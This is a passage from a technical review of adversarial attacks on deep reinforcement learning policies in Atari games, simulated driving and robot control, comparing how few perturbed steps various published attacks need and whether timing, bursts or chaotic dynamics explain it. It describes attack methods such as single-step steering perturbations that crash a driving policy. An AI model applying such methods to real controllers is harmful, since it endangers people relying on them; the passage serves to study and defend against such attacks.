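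The length of the episode is another problem, because a successful attack shortens it. Suppose a clean game lasts 2,000 steps and ten perturbations end it after 400. Those ten perturbations cover 2.5% of the steps in the attacked game but 0.5% of the steps in the clean one. Qu and colleagues show that games get shorter as they attack more frames, most clearly in Breakout. However, they describe 535 only as the average number of total frames, which could refer to attacked games or to clean ones.

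Sun and colleagues also tested the preference rule of Lin and colleagues on their own policies, and report that it needed five steps in Breakout at an attack rate of 4.5%, which implies a life of about 111 steps. Dividing 535 by five lives gives 107, so 535 looks more like the length of an attacked game than a normal one. The match could be a coincidence, because the two groups used different policies. If it isn't, the 1% is a share of the shortened game, and six frames would be an even smaller share of a normal game.

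The preference rule needed attacks on 25% of the steps in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but only 9.0% in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout when Sun and colleagues tested it. The 25% is an average over five games and two algorithms. Some of those games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, have many small rewards spread over a whole episode, so an attacker has to keep interfering to remove them all. Pong and Breakout depend on whether the paddle meets the ball, so most of the steps in between hardly matter. Lin and colleagues also required the rule to do as much damage as attacking every step, while Sun and colleagues only required it to match the damage of their own two-step attack. The lower percentages therefore don't necessarily mean that the rule worked better in 2020 than in 2017.

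In Pong, if six steps were 9.0% of the total, the attack ran over about 67 steps, which is far too short for a match to 21 points but plausible for one point. If the other attacks ran over the same number of steps, the figures on a common scale are as follows.

| Attack | Game | Attacked steps | Counted over | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rule, tested by Sun and colleagues | Pong | 6 | one point | 9.0% |
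| Learned attacker, Sun and colleagues | Pong | 3 | one point | about 4.5% |
| Learned timing, Yu and colleagues | Pong | up to about 97 | whole match | 3.9% |
| Predictive attacker, Sun and colleagues | Pong | 2 | one point | about 3% |
| Preference rule, tested by Sun and colleagues | Breakout | 5 | one life | 4.5% |
| Learned attacker, Sun and colleagues | Breakout | 3 | one life | about 2.7% |
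| Predictive attacker, Sun and colleagues | Breakout | 2 | one life | about 1.8% |
| Entropy rule, Qu and colleagues | Breakout | 6 | five lives | about 1.1% |

The figure of 97 steps assumes that an attacked match lasts as long as a clean one, which took about 2,500 steps on average. This works out to fewer than five steps per lost point, so "two steps" and "3.9% of steps" describe attacks of about the same intensity, even though they sound very different. To make a policy lose a whole match of Pong, an attacker has to interfere dozens of times, though each interference can be brief.

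### Does the timing matter?

Low attack rates alone don't show that fragility is concentrated, and Lin et al., Qu et al. and Sun et al. describe no matched random control.

Kos and Song compared perturbing 120 high-value frames with perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode. Only the attack on the high-value frames was very effective. The two attacks used nearly the same number of perturbations, so the difference might seem to come from timing.

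But the comparison also changes how the perturbations are grouped. A value estimate usually changes gradually during a rally, so frames above a threshold are likely to come in runs. Perturbations on every tenth frame are always isolated, and the policy has nine clean frames after each one to correct its mistake. If a Pong policy can survive any single wrong step, as in Sun and colleagues' version of the game, this control would have looked weak wherever the perturbations fell.

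Another experiment by Kos and Song supports this. They computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between, which did as much harm as computing a new one for every frame. A perturbation evidently still works several frames later. When they perturbed only every tenth frame, the clean frames in between probably protected the policy. Kos and Song may well be right that their high-value moments are special, but this experiment can't separate the effect of those moments from the effect of attacking several frames in a row.

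Only Yu and colleagues compared attacks at chosen steps with attacks at random steps using the same attack rate, victim and type of perturbation, so that only the timing varied. The table shows average returns over ten episodes.

| Game | Attack rate | No attack | Random steps | High value | Strong preference | Learned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3.9% | 18.4 | 15.4 | 15.7 | −11.4 | −21.0 |
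| Space Invaders | 10.3% | 1,063 | 1,292 | 1,018 | 398 | 103.5 |
| Seaquest | 13.5% | 1,280 | 978 | 662 | 746 | 362 |
| Riverraid | 17.9% | 12,912 | 8,981 | 7,014 | 3,495 | 446 |

These results are the best evidence from Atari that timing matters. In Pong, the policy's return was 18.4 without an attack and the lowest possible return is −21, so it had 39.4 points to lose. The learned attacker removed all of them, while random timing removed 3, or about 8%. In Riverraid, the learned attacker removed about 97% of the return and random timing about 30%. The contrast is weaker in Seaquest, at 72% and 24%.

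Some of these averages are unreliable. Random perturbations appear to have helped the policy in Space Invaders, surely by chance, because returns in that game vary so much between episodes (the standard deviation without an attack is about 800). The gaps in Pong and Riverraid are much too large to be likely due to chance.

At the same attack rate, a learned attacker that ends a game early perturbs fewer steps in total than a random attacker does in a longer game. The learned attacker presumably cut games short in Riverraid, so the comparison there probably understates how much timing matters.

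Some of the learned attacker's advantage in Pong could still come from hitting several steps in a row, as in Kos and Song's experiment. The learned attacker could perturb any number of consecutive steps. A random attacker that perturbs 3.9% of steps has about a 0.15% chance of hitting any two given consecutive steps. That comes to roughly four such pairs in a 2,500-step match, nearly all of them at harmless moments.

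The high-value rule offers a rough check because it probably also picks runs of steps. In Pong it did no more harm than random timing, so runs of perturbations don't seem to be enough if they come at the wrong moments. This may be because the estimated value peaks just before the policy wins a point, when the ball is already on its way past the opponent and the paddle's next move hardly matters. It is harder to see why the same rule worked so well for Kos and Song. They attacked an A3C policy instead of a DQN policy, and their attack rate was about 10% if the attacked episodes were about as long as those in the control. At that rate, the rule may have covered more of the moments that matter.

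A better control would keep the learned attacker's runs of attacks intact but move them to random points in the game. None of these studies ran this control. If the moved runs did little harm, the harm from the original runs would have to depend on the moments the attacker chose.

There is also some indirect evidence that different methods pick out similar moments. Sun and colleagues computed their own measure of predicted damage and Lin and colleagues' preference measure along the same trajectories in Pong and Breakout, and the two followed similar trends. That would be expected if both track the ball's approach. However, the steps that Yu and colleagues' attacker chose in Pong and Space Invaders had a wide range of preferences and values, not only the highest ones. A strong preference therefore seems to be a useful but incomplete sign of a good moment to attack.

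Concentration varies a lot between games. In Pong, the learned attacker did the maximum damage while perturbing fewer than 4% of the steps. In Riverraid it had to perturb more than one step in six, which is hard to describe as a few decisive moments. Pong is the most common test case in this literature, and it may be an unusually favourable one, because every point depends on whether the paddle is in the right place at the right moment.

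These experiments don't show whether the task or the policy is responsible, because no better player took over after the errors. In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute policy with the same architecture but a different random starting point, and applied the simpler rules to the substitute's values and preferences. In Pong, the learned attacker still cut the return to −17.2 at an attack rate of 3.1%. In the other games, no method beat random timing, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the key steps do not transfer easily between policies. If so, the weak points would depend more on the policy than on the task. But they also report that the perturbations failed more often in those games, so the experiment can't show whether the two policies were weak at different moments.

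### From 25% to 1%

Better choice of when to attack explains part of the fall in reported attack rates. The clearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained their attackers for 10 million frames and then for 200 million, keeping the victims and the penalty for each attack the same. In Riverraid, longer training reduced the attack rate from 27.8% to 17.9% and the victim's return from 888 to 446. In Space Invaders, the attack rate fell from 26.0% to 10.3% and the return from 714 to 103.5.

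Sun and colleagues also used the same policies throughout their comparison. Replacing the preference rule with prediction reduced the number of attacked steps from six to two in Pong and from five to two in Breakout. Timing does not explain all of this reduction, because their attacker also chose which wrong action to cause. Pushing the paddle in the most harmful direction twice may well do more damage than causing the action the policy ranks lowest six times.

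On this evidence, better choices of when to attack reduce the number of steps by a factor of about two or three, but the drop from 25% to 1% is a factor of 25. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from comparing an average over five games with the most extreme case in Breakout, and from the less demanding criterion for success. The perturbations also differed in strength. Kos and Song changed each pixel by at most 0.001 in their timing experiments, while Yu and colleagues allowed 0.01 and Qu and colleagues could turn a black pixel white. A stronger perturbation is more likely to change the action at the chosen moment, so the attacker wastes fewer attempts.

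These studies provide no evidence that the policies got weaker between 2017 and 2023, but they don't rule it out, because each group attacked its own set of policies and nobody ran the whole series of attacks on a single policy. The counts are only upper bounds, so they would probably fall as attackers improve, even if the policies never changed.

### Newer attacks

These counts are now mostly of historical interest. The attacked policies were small networks trained with algorithms from the 2010s, usually without any defence. More recent studies test stronger perturbations and defended policies, but they don't show whether the old counts would hold up against a properly matched control.

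*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that alters observations using a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Its Pong results show how much an attack's effect depends on the victim policy. Blurring the picture reduced an undefended DQN policy to −21, the worst possible score, but a policy with a defence called DMBP still scored 20. In a separate test of the diffusion attack at different frequencies, even infrequent attacks reduced the return significantly, and more frequent ones reduced it further. This fits the older finding that an attacker doesn't need to perturb every step. However, the return could fall in this way even if every step mattered equally, so the result isn't evidence that fragility is concentrated in a few states.

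He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that in earlier attacks aimed at future rewards, each perturbation is only weakly connected to the next. Their attacker uses a transformer, a network designed for sequences, to make each perturbation depend on the previous ones. They report that it matches or beats the main existing attacks in Atari games, simulated control tasks and a football simulator. If the gains do come from coordinating the perturbations, that is another reason not to rank steps by the damage from perturbing each one alone.

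## Attack experiments in simulated driving and robot control

An Atari policy picks from a short list of moves, so a perturbation that doesn't change its choice has no effect on the game. A policy that steers a car or moves a robot's joints usually outputs continuous values, so almost any change to the input changes the action a little. Cars and robots also have momentum, so a wrong command can keep doing damage after the policy's observations are correct again.

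Attacks in simulated driving and robot control have needed the fewest steps. Sun and colleagues attacked a single step to crash a simulated car and a single step to ruin a one-legged robot's run. But other work suggests that attacking in short bursts works just as well as attacking isolated, carefully chosen steps, and that some learned controllers amplify tiny disturbances until the robot behaves completely differently. If so, a low count needn't mean that a few states are unusually fragile.

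### One wrong steering command

Sun and colleagues trained their main TORCS driving policy with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and the policy controlled only the steering. At every step, the attacker considered 200 steering values and predicted where each would leave the car three steps later, with the policy back in control after the first step. It attacked if the car's predicted distance from the middle of the road differed enough from normal. The attacker had to look ahead because a wrong command usually took a couple of steps to show its effect.

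Perturbing a single step was enough to cause a failure. Over 2,000 episodes at various thresholds, the attack did the most damage at a threshold of about 0.82, and it usually ended in a collision or a loss of control.

To check the predictions, Sun and colleagues forced the different steering values at each step of a single drive, starting from the same conditions every time. The model correctly predicted whether the car would crash about 81.5% of the time. This accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many of the commands led to a crash. If four in five were harmless, a model that always predicted "no crash" would have scored 80%.

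The policy regained control at the next step, so each crash depended on both the error and the policy's failure to correct it. A better driver might have saved the car in some of these cases. The attacker could also choose any steering value, including full lock, and used a perturbation method that Sun and colleagues say has a 100% success rate. So the result is better evidence of what one bad steering command can do than of how easily a small perturbation can produce one.

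Later attacks on driving policies have similar counts. *Less is More* (2024) describes an attacker that learns when to strike and, in most cases, causes collisions in more than 90% of runs within three attacks. Measuring how much of this is due to timing would require the collision rate for three attacks at random moments. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) starts from the premise that good opportunities to attack a driving policy are rare and depend on the context. It also notes that limiting how often an attacker may strike often makes its training unstable, because it explores too little. A poorly trained attacker wastes steps, so a high attack count may reflect the attacker's training more than the driving policy's robustness.

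### Strong preferences on easy stretches

Lin and colleagues' preference rule doesn't work on the DDPG driver, because a policy that outputs one steering value has no action probabilities to compare. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a second driver with A3C, which chose from seven steering settings. On this driver, an attack using the preference rule needed about 80 of the episode's 400 steps to do as much damage as Sun and colleagues' attack did in one. Some of that gap may exist because Sun and colleagues' attacker could pick the most harmful action, but the two methods also targeted different steps.

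In one drive, the predictive attack favoured steps 105 to 135, where the car was close to a corner and unstable, while the preference rule favoured steps 65 to 95, where the car was going straight. Sun and colleagues explain that the driver collects more reward on the straight, so it has a strong preference there even though an error does little harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. On a straight road, the policy gives the central steering setting a probability of 0.97 and the worst setting almost 0, so the preference measure is about 0.97. In a corner, two neighbouring settings are both safe, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The worst setting sends the car off the road and again has a probability of almost 0, so the measure is only 0.5 and the rule would attack on the straight first.

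The measure depends on how far the network rates its top action above the others, which may not match how much return a wrong action would lose. Training can widen this mismatch, because algorithms such as A3C can keep raising the probability of an action that is only slightly but consistently better than the alternatives, until the policy chooses it almost every time.

In Pong, the preference rule and the predictive attack picked out similar moments. This makes sense because most actions in Pong make no difference until the ball approaches, so the policy has little reason to prefer one before then. A driving policy, by contrast, earns reward at every step and nearly always prefers one action. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) says the preference rule attacks "decisive states", meaning those where the policy is most confident.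 The driving result is a good reason not to define decisive states by the policy's confidence.

### Robots that can fall

Sun and colleagues tested their learned attacker on simulated robots controlled by policies trained with PPO. They trained versions of the attacker that could attack between one and five times per episode, each for 8 million frames. The table gives the number of steps needed to reduce the reward significantly.

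| Task | Attacked steps | Share of a 1,000-step episode | Does a fall end the episode in the standard version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 0.1% | yes |
| InvertedPendulum | 2 | 0.2% | yes |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.3% | yes |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 0.5% | no |

The percentages assume episodes of 1,000 steps, the default limit in Hopper's official description, because Sun and colleagues don't give the length of their episodes. They also estimate that a step takes about 4 milliseconds, or 20 milliseconds for five steps, but the official description gives 8 milliseconds for each decision in Hopper. The step counts are therefore more reliable than the percentages or the times.

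The attacks needed fewer steps against the three robots that can fall than against HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner that can't. The scoring rules are probably part of the reason. A robot that falls loses all its remaining reward, while HalfCheetah keeps earning reward until time runs out, so making it stumble removes a few steps' worth of reward rather than hundreds.

The HalfCheetah result is more informative than its higher count suggests. Five steps directly account for only about 0.5% of the reward, so a significant loss must come from what happens afterwards. Perhaps the body lands on its back and the policy has never learned to run from there. In Hopper, the episode ends before we can see whether the policy could have recovered.

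The robots' physical differences may also matter, since a hopper has only one foot to catch itself with and a walker has two. But the inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, needs constant correction and still survived one wrong step. With only four tasks and no precise definition of a significant loss, the order of the counts can't show which explanation is right. Running the same attack on Hopper with the rule about falling switched off would help, because the damage would shrink if the rule caused most of it.

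### Bursts of errors

Attackers who pick isolated steps need access to the robot's sensors at arbitrary moments throughout an episode. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider such access unrealistic and allow their attacker only a short run of consecutive steps. On MuJoCo robots, attacks in these short windows did as much damage as attacks on steps scattered over the episode. They also found situations in which attacks at sporadic key moments did not do enough damage.

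Consecutive errors can be effective against a good controller because they add up before it can correct them. Suppose each wrong command pushes a robot one unit off course, and the policy removes a fifth of any deviation at every step. After three wrong commands in a row, the deviation is $1+0.8+0.64=2.44$. If the three commands are ten steps apart, the policy almost undoes each error before the next, and the deviation never exceeds about 1.12. A robot that falls at a deviation of 2 would therefore fall only when the errors are consecutive.

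In this example, the burst would work anywhere in the episode, so no state would be more fragile than any other. Three steps out of 1,000 would be enough to bring the robot down because it can't tolerate many errors in a row.

Real robots are presumably somewhere in between. Krish and Rahmati use ideas from critical-moment attacks to design their own attack and describe its windows as critical, so their result isn't evidence that attacking any window would work. But it does undermine the assumption that the vulnerable unit is a single step, so it may be better to look for fragile stretches of a few steps each.

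Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker to choose the steps at which a fixed adversary would perturb a continuous-control policy. They report that the timed attack did more damage than the same kind of attack at every step. This is probably because some of the fixed adversary's perturbations accidentally help the robot. The adversary can't choose to skip those steps itself, so leaving them out makes the attack stronger. Timing clearly matters here, but the comparison doesn't show how few steps would be enough.

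Results from He and colleagues show the same pattern, although they argue that timed attacks are weaker because critical states are hard to find. They attacked a DQN policy that averaged 356 points in Breakout. With full access to the network, a gradient attack at every step cut the average to 34, while the preference rule cut it only to 58. When they had to compute the perturbations on a substitute network, the attack at every step cut it to 118 and the preference rule cut it to 68. The preference rule also went from the weaker attack to the stronger one for all three other learning algorithms they tested. At many steps, a badly aimed perturbation may serve the attacker worse than no perturbation.

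The attack that He and colleagues developed perturbs every step, so it doesn't show how few steps an attack needs to perturb. Each perturbation takes account of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. The attack was more effective with all three spans than with the shortest one alone, which suggests that the errors work together over spans longer than 5 steps. In their football simulator, simpler attacks often made the player lose the ball, while the coordinated attack tended to make the player pass it to an opponent.

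They also attacked Pong policies that had been trained adversarially, meaning on perturbed inputs. The preference rule reduced these policies' returns by less than three points on average, while the coordinated attack brought them down to between about −8 and −12. The moment when the ball reaches the paddle is just as decisive with this training as without it, so the small loss under the preference rule shows that a decisive state need not be fragile, and that its fragility depends on the attack.

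Training methods can also use differences between states. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the adversary adjusts its strength to an estimate of how critical the current state is, so that the agent can still complete the task after a perturbation. Policies trained this way were more robust over a wide range of perturbation sizes than policies trained against an adversary of fixed or random strength. This is indirect evidence that some states tolerate much less interference than others, but it doesn't show that the sensitive states are few.

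### Disturbances that grow on their own

The robot in the example above removed a fifth of every deviation. If its policy let deviations grow instead, an attacker might need only to give it one tiny push and wait.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this growth with the maximal Lyapunov exponent, a standard tool for studying chaos. It describes how the gap $d_t$ between two trajectories that start almost in the same place changes over time:

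$$d_t\approx d_0\,e^{\lambda_1 t}.$$

More exactly, $\lambda_1$ is the long-run average growth rate for a vanishingly small starting gap $d_0$.

If $\lambda_1$ is negative, the two trajectories come together again. If it is positive, a tiny gap between them grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step until it is as wide as the robot's normal range of motion. A system is chaotic if nearby trajectories separate like this but stay within a bounded region.

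Young and Pugeault tested policies on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). They disturbed 20 starting states by 0.0001 in each dimension and tracked how the disturbances grew over 1,000 steps, shrinking them back every ten steps to keep them small enough to measure.

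In the simple tasks of moving a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 policies had negative exponents, so disturbances died out. On a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, all three algorithms produced chaotic motion. In one SAC example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps.

The table gives the results for Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model. The fourth column is calculated from the exponents and is only rough, because growth slows once the deviation is large.

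| Task | Return (maximum 1,000) | Exponent | Steps for a disturbance to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | about 280 |
| Cart-pole balance | 979 | 0.025 | about 370 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 781 | 0.015 | about 620 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 0.169 | about 55 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 0.161 | about 57 |
| Walker, running | 646 | 0.135 | about 68 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 | 0.034 | about 270 |

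The cheetah's exponent is only about a fifth of the walking robot's. HalfCheetah, which has a similar body, needed the most attacked steps in Sun and colleagues' experiments, and slower growth may be another reason why. This is only a guess, because the policies and task versions were different.

These experiments disturbed the robot itself rather than its observations. An observation attack disturbs the robot indirectly, because a slightly wrong observation leads to a slightly wrong torque, which leaves the body in a slightly different position one step later. The disturbance can then grow in the same way even if every later observation is correct.

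#### Does the policy cause the growth?

When a passive controller took no actions, the exponent was zero in every task. Young and Pugeault conclude that the policies directly influence how stable the system is. However, the comparison is unfair for the walker, because any controller that keeps it upright has a harder task. Without control, the walker collapses and lies on the ground, where a small disturbance makes little difference.

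In a later experiment that allows a better comparison, Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, fine-tuned trained policies without changing the physics. They picked the run with the highest return out of 128 practice runs, then rewarded the policy for staying close to that run and moving along it. For a simulated humanoid walking under a SAC policy, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003, while the average return rose slightly, from 920 to 940. Across six walker and humanoid tasks, SAC's exponents fell by factors of about 8 to 56.

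These tasks therefore don't require a successful policy to be highly sensitive. At least for SAC, another policy can earn about as much reward on the same robot while amplifying disturbances far less. Young and Pugeault claim a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO too, but their figures don't support this. PPO's exponent in the walking task rose slightly, from 0.046 to 0.053, and its humanoid policies had barely learned the tasks in the first place.

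The reductions concern small disturbances to the robot's state. A natural follow-up would be to test separately whether it also takes more attacked steps to make the fine-tuned policies fail.

#### Divergence and lost return

A robot can end up on a different trajectory without doing any worse. Dreamer's point-mass policy produced chaotic motion, but Young and Pugeault measured a negative Lyapunov exponent for its rewards. The point mass kept moving around within a high-reward region, so its exact path hardly affected its rewards.

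The exponents for reward were also positive for the walker and the cheetah. Young and Pugeault applied a single initial disturbance to a walking SAC policy and varied only the size of the disturbance. The total reward changed sharply and irregularly with that size, and some disturbances led to very poor runs even though the policy did well on average.

If most trajectories earn a high return, pushing the robot from one to another at random usually lowers the return only slightly. To do more damage, the attacker has to find a disturbance that leads to a low-return trajectory. In a deterministic simulator, the attacker can do this by trial and error. Elsewhere, chaos also hinders the attacker by making a disturbance's outcome hard to predict. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats $1/\lambda_1$ as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively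 meaningless. For Dreamer's walking policy, that is about six steps. A more accurate model extends the horizon only slowly. If its initial error is 1% of the robot's range of motion, the forecast is useless after about 30 steps.

For discounted returns, a short calculation shows when growth becomes a problem. Suppose that a disturbance of size $\delta$ grows by $e^{\lambda_1}$ per step, and that each unit of deviation changes the reward by at most $L$. The total change in the discounted return is then at most

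$$L\delta\sum_{t\ge 0}(\gamma e^{\lambda_1})^t=\frac{L\delta}{1-\gamma e^{\lambda_1}},$$

as long as $\lambda_1<-\ln\gamma$. Above that threshold, the sum has no limit and small disturbances come with no such guarantee. Young and Pugeault cite a proof with the same threshold for small changes to a policy's parameters. With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01. All seven exponents in the table are above it, while five of the six fine-tuned SAC policies in the later experiment would be below it.

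Young and Pugeault also tried to reduce the growth during training by penalising Dreamer V3 when its predictions of the future spread out. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but stayed positive in all but one. When they added random noise to every observation, the new policies earned more reward than the originals in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. Less growth seems to make policies more robust, but because the noise was added at every step, this test can't show whether a few steps caused the losses.

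### How to tell the two explanations apart

A low count of attacked steps fits both explanations, just as a five-step attack could not tell the made-up tasks A and C apart. These tests would give different results in the two cases:

| Test | If a few states are fragile | If disturbances grow from almost anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb one step per episode, trying every step in turn | Large losses at a few steps | Similar losses at most steps, with less to lose near the end |
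| Move a successful burst to a random time | Much less damage | About as much damage |
| Protect the steps the attacker chose | Little damage remains | The attacker does well with other steps |
| Make the perturbation ten times smaller | Little or no damage | Similar divergence a little later |

The last test works because a small disturbance that grows exponentially soon reaches the same deviation as a larger one; with an exponent of 0.161, a disturbance one tenth the size needs only about 14 more steps. If a robot instead has to make one large error at a particular moment, such as misplacing a foot, a perturbation too small to cause that error has no effect.

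*ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents with learned world models, includes periodic attacks, which target every $n$th frame regardless of what is happening. These provide another useful comparison, because if a periodic attack needed no more steps than a carefully timed one, timing could hardly explain why so few steps were enough. These agents also carry a memory from one step to the next, so a false observation can keep influencing their actions even if the robot has barely moved off course. A low count of attacked steps could therefore reflect errors that build up in the agent's memory.

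The Lyapunov exponents above can't show which states are fragile, because they are averages over 1,000 steps. An average of 0.1 could mean that deviations grow by about 10% at every step, or that they grow 2.7-fold once every ten steps, when a foot hits the ground, and stay the same in between.

Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, use a version of the exponent that has a separate value for each state:

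$$\sigma(s,T)=\frac{1}{T}\ln g(s,T).$$

Here $g(s,T)$ is the largest factor by which a tiny deviation from $s$ can grow over the next $T$ steps. It is calculated by running the policy from $s$ and from neighbouring states and comparing the end states. A map of $\sigma$ would show whether growth is confined to a few parts of the state space. If $\sigma$ is at most 0.01 throughout a convex region, two trajectories that start there can move apart by a factor of at most 1.22 in 20 steps. If the limit on $\sigma$ is 0.16, the factor is at most about 25.

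Nasir and Zenati use a grid of states, which is impractical for a walker whose state has 18 dimensions. Calculating $\sigma$ only at the states the robot visits would take less computation, with 18 extra simulations for each state.

Nasir and Zenati expect a safe policy to have high values around obstacles, because it should steer nearby trajectories away in different directions. Divergence there is a sign that the policy is avoiding danger, so high values alone do not identify fragile states. Identifying them would require comparing the map with the return lost after a perturbation at each state.

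Sun and colleagues' driving experiment comes closest to mapping where a policy is fragile. They forced different steering errors at each step of one drive and recorded which ones led to a crash. Only some did, and their attack tended to strike on the approach to a corner, so this driving policy was probably more fragile on some stretches than on others. They made no such map for the MuJoCo robots, so the single attacked step that made the hopper fall could have been one of a handful of vulnerable steps or one of hundreds.

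## Experiments that force or replace actions without altering what the agent sees

Sun and colleagues forced steering errors on their driving policy without changing its observations, but only to check their predictions. In other studies, forcing actions is the whole experiment. The policy sees the true observation and picks an action, but the software carries out a different one.

Forcing an action measures how much harm an error does, regardless of how easily the network can be fooled into making it. This measurement still combines the harm due to the task itself with the harm due to how well the agent recovers. Forcing actions can't identify fragile states by itself, because an attacker may have no perturbation that makes the agent choose the harmful action.

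Most of these experiments come from research on explaining or teaching agents, and their designers weren't trying to measure fragility.

### Keeping the policy only where it matters

Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, asked how many of a policy's decisions they could replace with a default action, which was to repeat the agent's previous action. They ran each policy many times with the default action in randomly selected states, and recorded which runs still reached a set return. They ranked the states by how strongly success depended on keeping the policy's own choice there, with statistics that software testers use to trace a bug to a line of code. They then built pruned policies that follow the original in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else.

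The table shows the share of steps at which the original policy had to stay in control to keep 90% of its return. For Atari games, return is measured from the level of random play. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and in MiniGrid, an agent has to find the gap in a wall.

| Task | Ranked states, repeat previous action | Randomly chosen states, repeat previous action | Ranked states, random action |
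|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22% | 69% | 61% |
| Pong | 42% | 78% | 96% |
| Breakout | 54% | 99% | 95% |
| MiniGrid | 76% | 98% | 72% |
| Seaquest | 92% | 91% | not reported |
| Space Invaders | 93% | 100% | 95% |
| Phoenix | 97% | 92% | 71% |
| Riverraid | 99% | 100% | never reached 90% |

Concentration was uncommon among the 23 Atari games. In four of them (Krull, Pong, Breakout and James Bond), a pruned policy recovered 90% of the return while using the original policy at fewer than 60% of steps. Thirteen games required the original policy at 84% to 99% of steps, and in the other six no pruned policy recovered 90% of the return.

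Pouget and colleagues describe their results more favourably because they also count distinct states. Their pruned policies often take the default action in most of the states encountered in testing, but a policy may spend nearly all its time in a small share of those states. In Demon Attack, for example, the pruned policy needed the original policy in only 20% of states, and those states accounted for 98% of its steps. The share of steps is the better measure here because an attacker's budget limits how many steps it can attack.

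The high shares don't prove that importance is spread evenly over those games, since a better ranking might have needed fewer steps. In Seaquest, the ranking did no better than a random choice of states. To keep the number of states manageable, Pouget and colleagues shrank each Atari screen to 18 by 14 pixels, which can blur details that matter. When they replaced the Breakout picture with the coordinates of the ball and paddle, the share fell from 54% to 41%. In Boxing, 75% of the states the pruned policy visited had never come up during the ranking, so it mostly took default actions and recovered only 30% of the return. They stopped every Atari episode after 600 steps, so the results cover only the opening of a long game.

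Another result suggests that playing well in the most important states isn't enough. Pouget and colleagues compared a CartPole policy that earned the maximum return of 200 with one that earned 97 because its training was stopped early. The two policies chose the same action in about 64% of all states, but in 80% of the states ranked in the top tenth by importance. Pouget and colleagues suggest that policies learn how to act in the most important states first, and that most of the difference between these two is in lower-ranked states.

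### The cost of a run of random actions

The pruned policies take default actions throughout an episode, so they don't show what a single lapse would cost. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this directly. They define the true criticality of step $t$ as

$$c(t,n;\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_\gamma]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R_\gamma],$$

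where $R_\gamma$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onward and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the same policy with $n$ random actions in a row, starting at $t$. To estimate it, they saved the game at step $t$, ran it forward normally, and then reloaded it at least ten times for each $n$ with different random actions.

They did this for $n$ from 1 to 32 in Pong and Beam Rider. In each game, they used one A3C policy and one policy trained with APE-X, a relative of DQN. The Pong policies won by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21, while the Beam Rider policies were of intermediate skill.

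For the A3C policy in Beam Rider, a single random action rarely had much effect unless the policy strongly preferred some actions to others. Sixteen random actions in a row usually did some damage even where the preference was weak. Grushin and colleagues measured this preference the way Lin and colleagues did to time attacks, but used the logarithms of the action probabilities. The measure was a noisy guide, since even at its highest values, many sequences of up to four random actions had almost no effect.

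Measuring true criticality while an agent is running takes too long, so Grushin and colleagues used the preference measure to estimate a safety margin. This is the number of random actions that, with about 95% confidence, will reduce return by no more than a chosen amount. They also looked at the last step before the agent was destroyed in each of 100 Beam Rider episodes. This step was among the 5% with the strongest preferences in 47% of cases for A3C and 22% for APE-X. If deaths were unrelated to preference, both figures would be about 5%.

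These deaths happened without any forced errors, and the ranking comes from the network's own action preferences. Grushin and colleagues couldn't rank the final steps by true criticality, because a random action makes little difference when the policy is about to get the agent destroyed anyway. The 47% is therefore evidence that accidents cluster at moments when the policy has strong action preferences, but it doesn't show that few steps account for most of the return.

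They conclude that a human supervising only 5% of decisions could potentially prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This depends on whether a human could still save the agent one step before its death, which they didn't test. With a tolerance of one unit of discounted reward, the A3C policy's safety margin fell from an average of 9.2 actions over whole episodes to 3.4 actions four steps before a death, which gave some warning. For APE-X, the margin four steps before a death was 4.5 actions, barely below its average of 4.7.

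### Steps that a second network can randomise

In *StateMask*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a second network to decide at each step whether to let the policy act or to replace its action with a random one. They trained this network to keep the average return as close as possible to the original policy's. The steps where it lets the policy act count as important.

Across ten games, from Pong and CartPole to Connect 4 and StarCraft II, the replacements changed the discounted return by 0% to 15%, with an average of about 5%. These small changes don't by themselves show that most steps are unimportant, because a network that replaced almost no actions would also preserve the return. Cheng and colleagues plot the share of randomised steps for only two games. In five of the ten, including CartPole and StarCraft II, they set the bonus for randomising more steps to zero.

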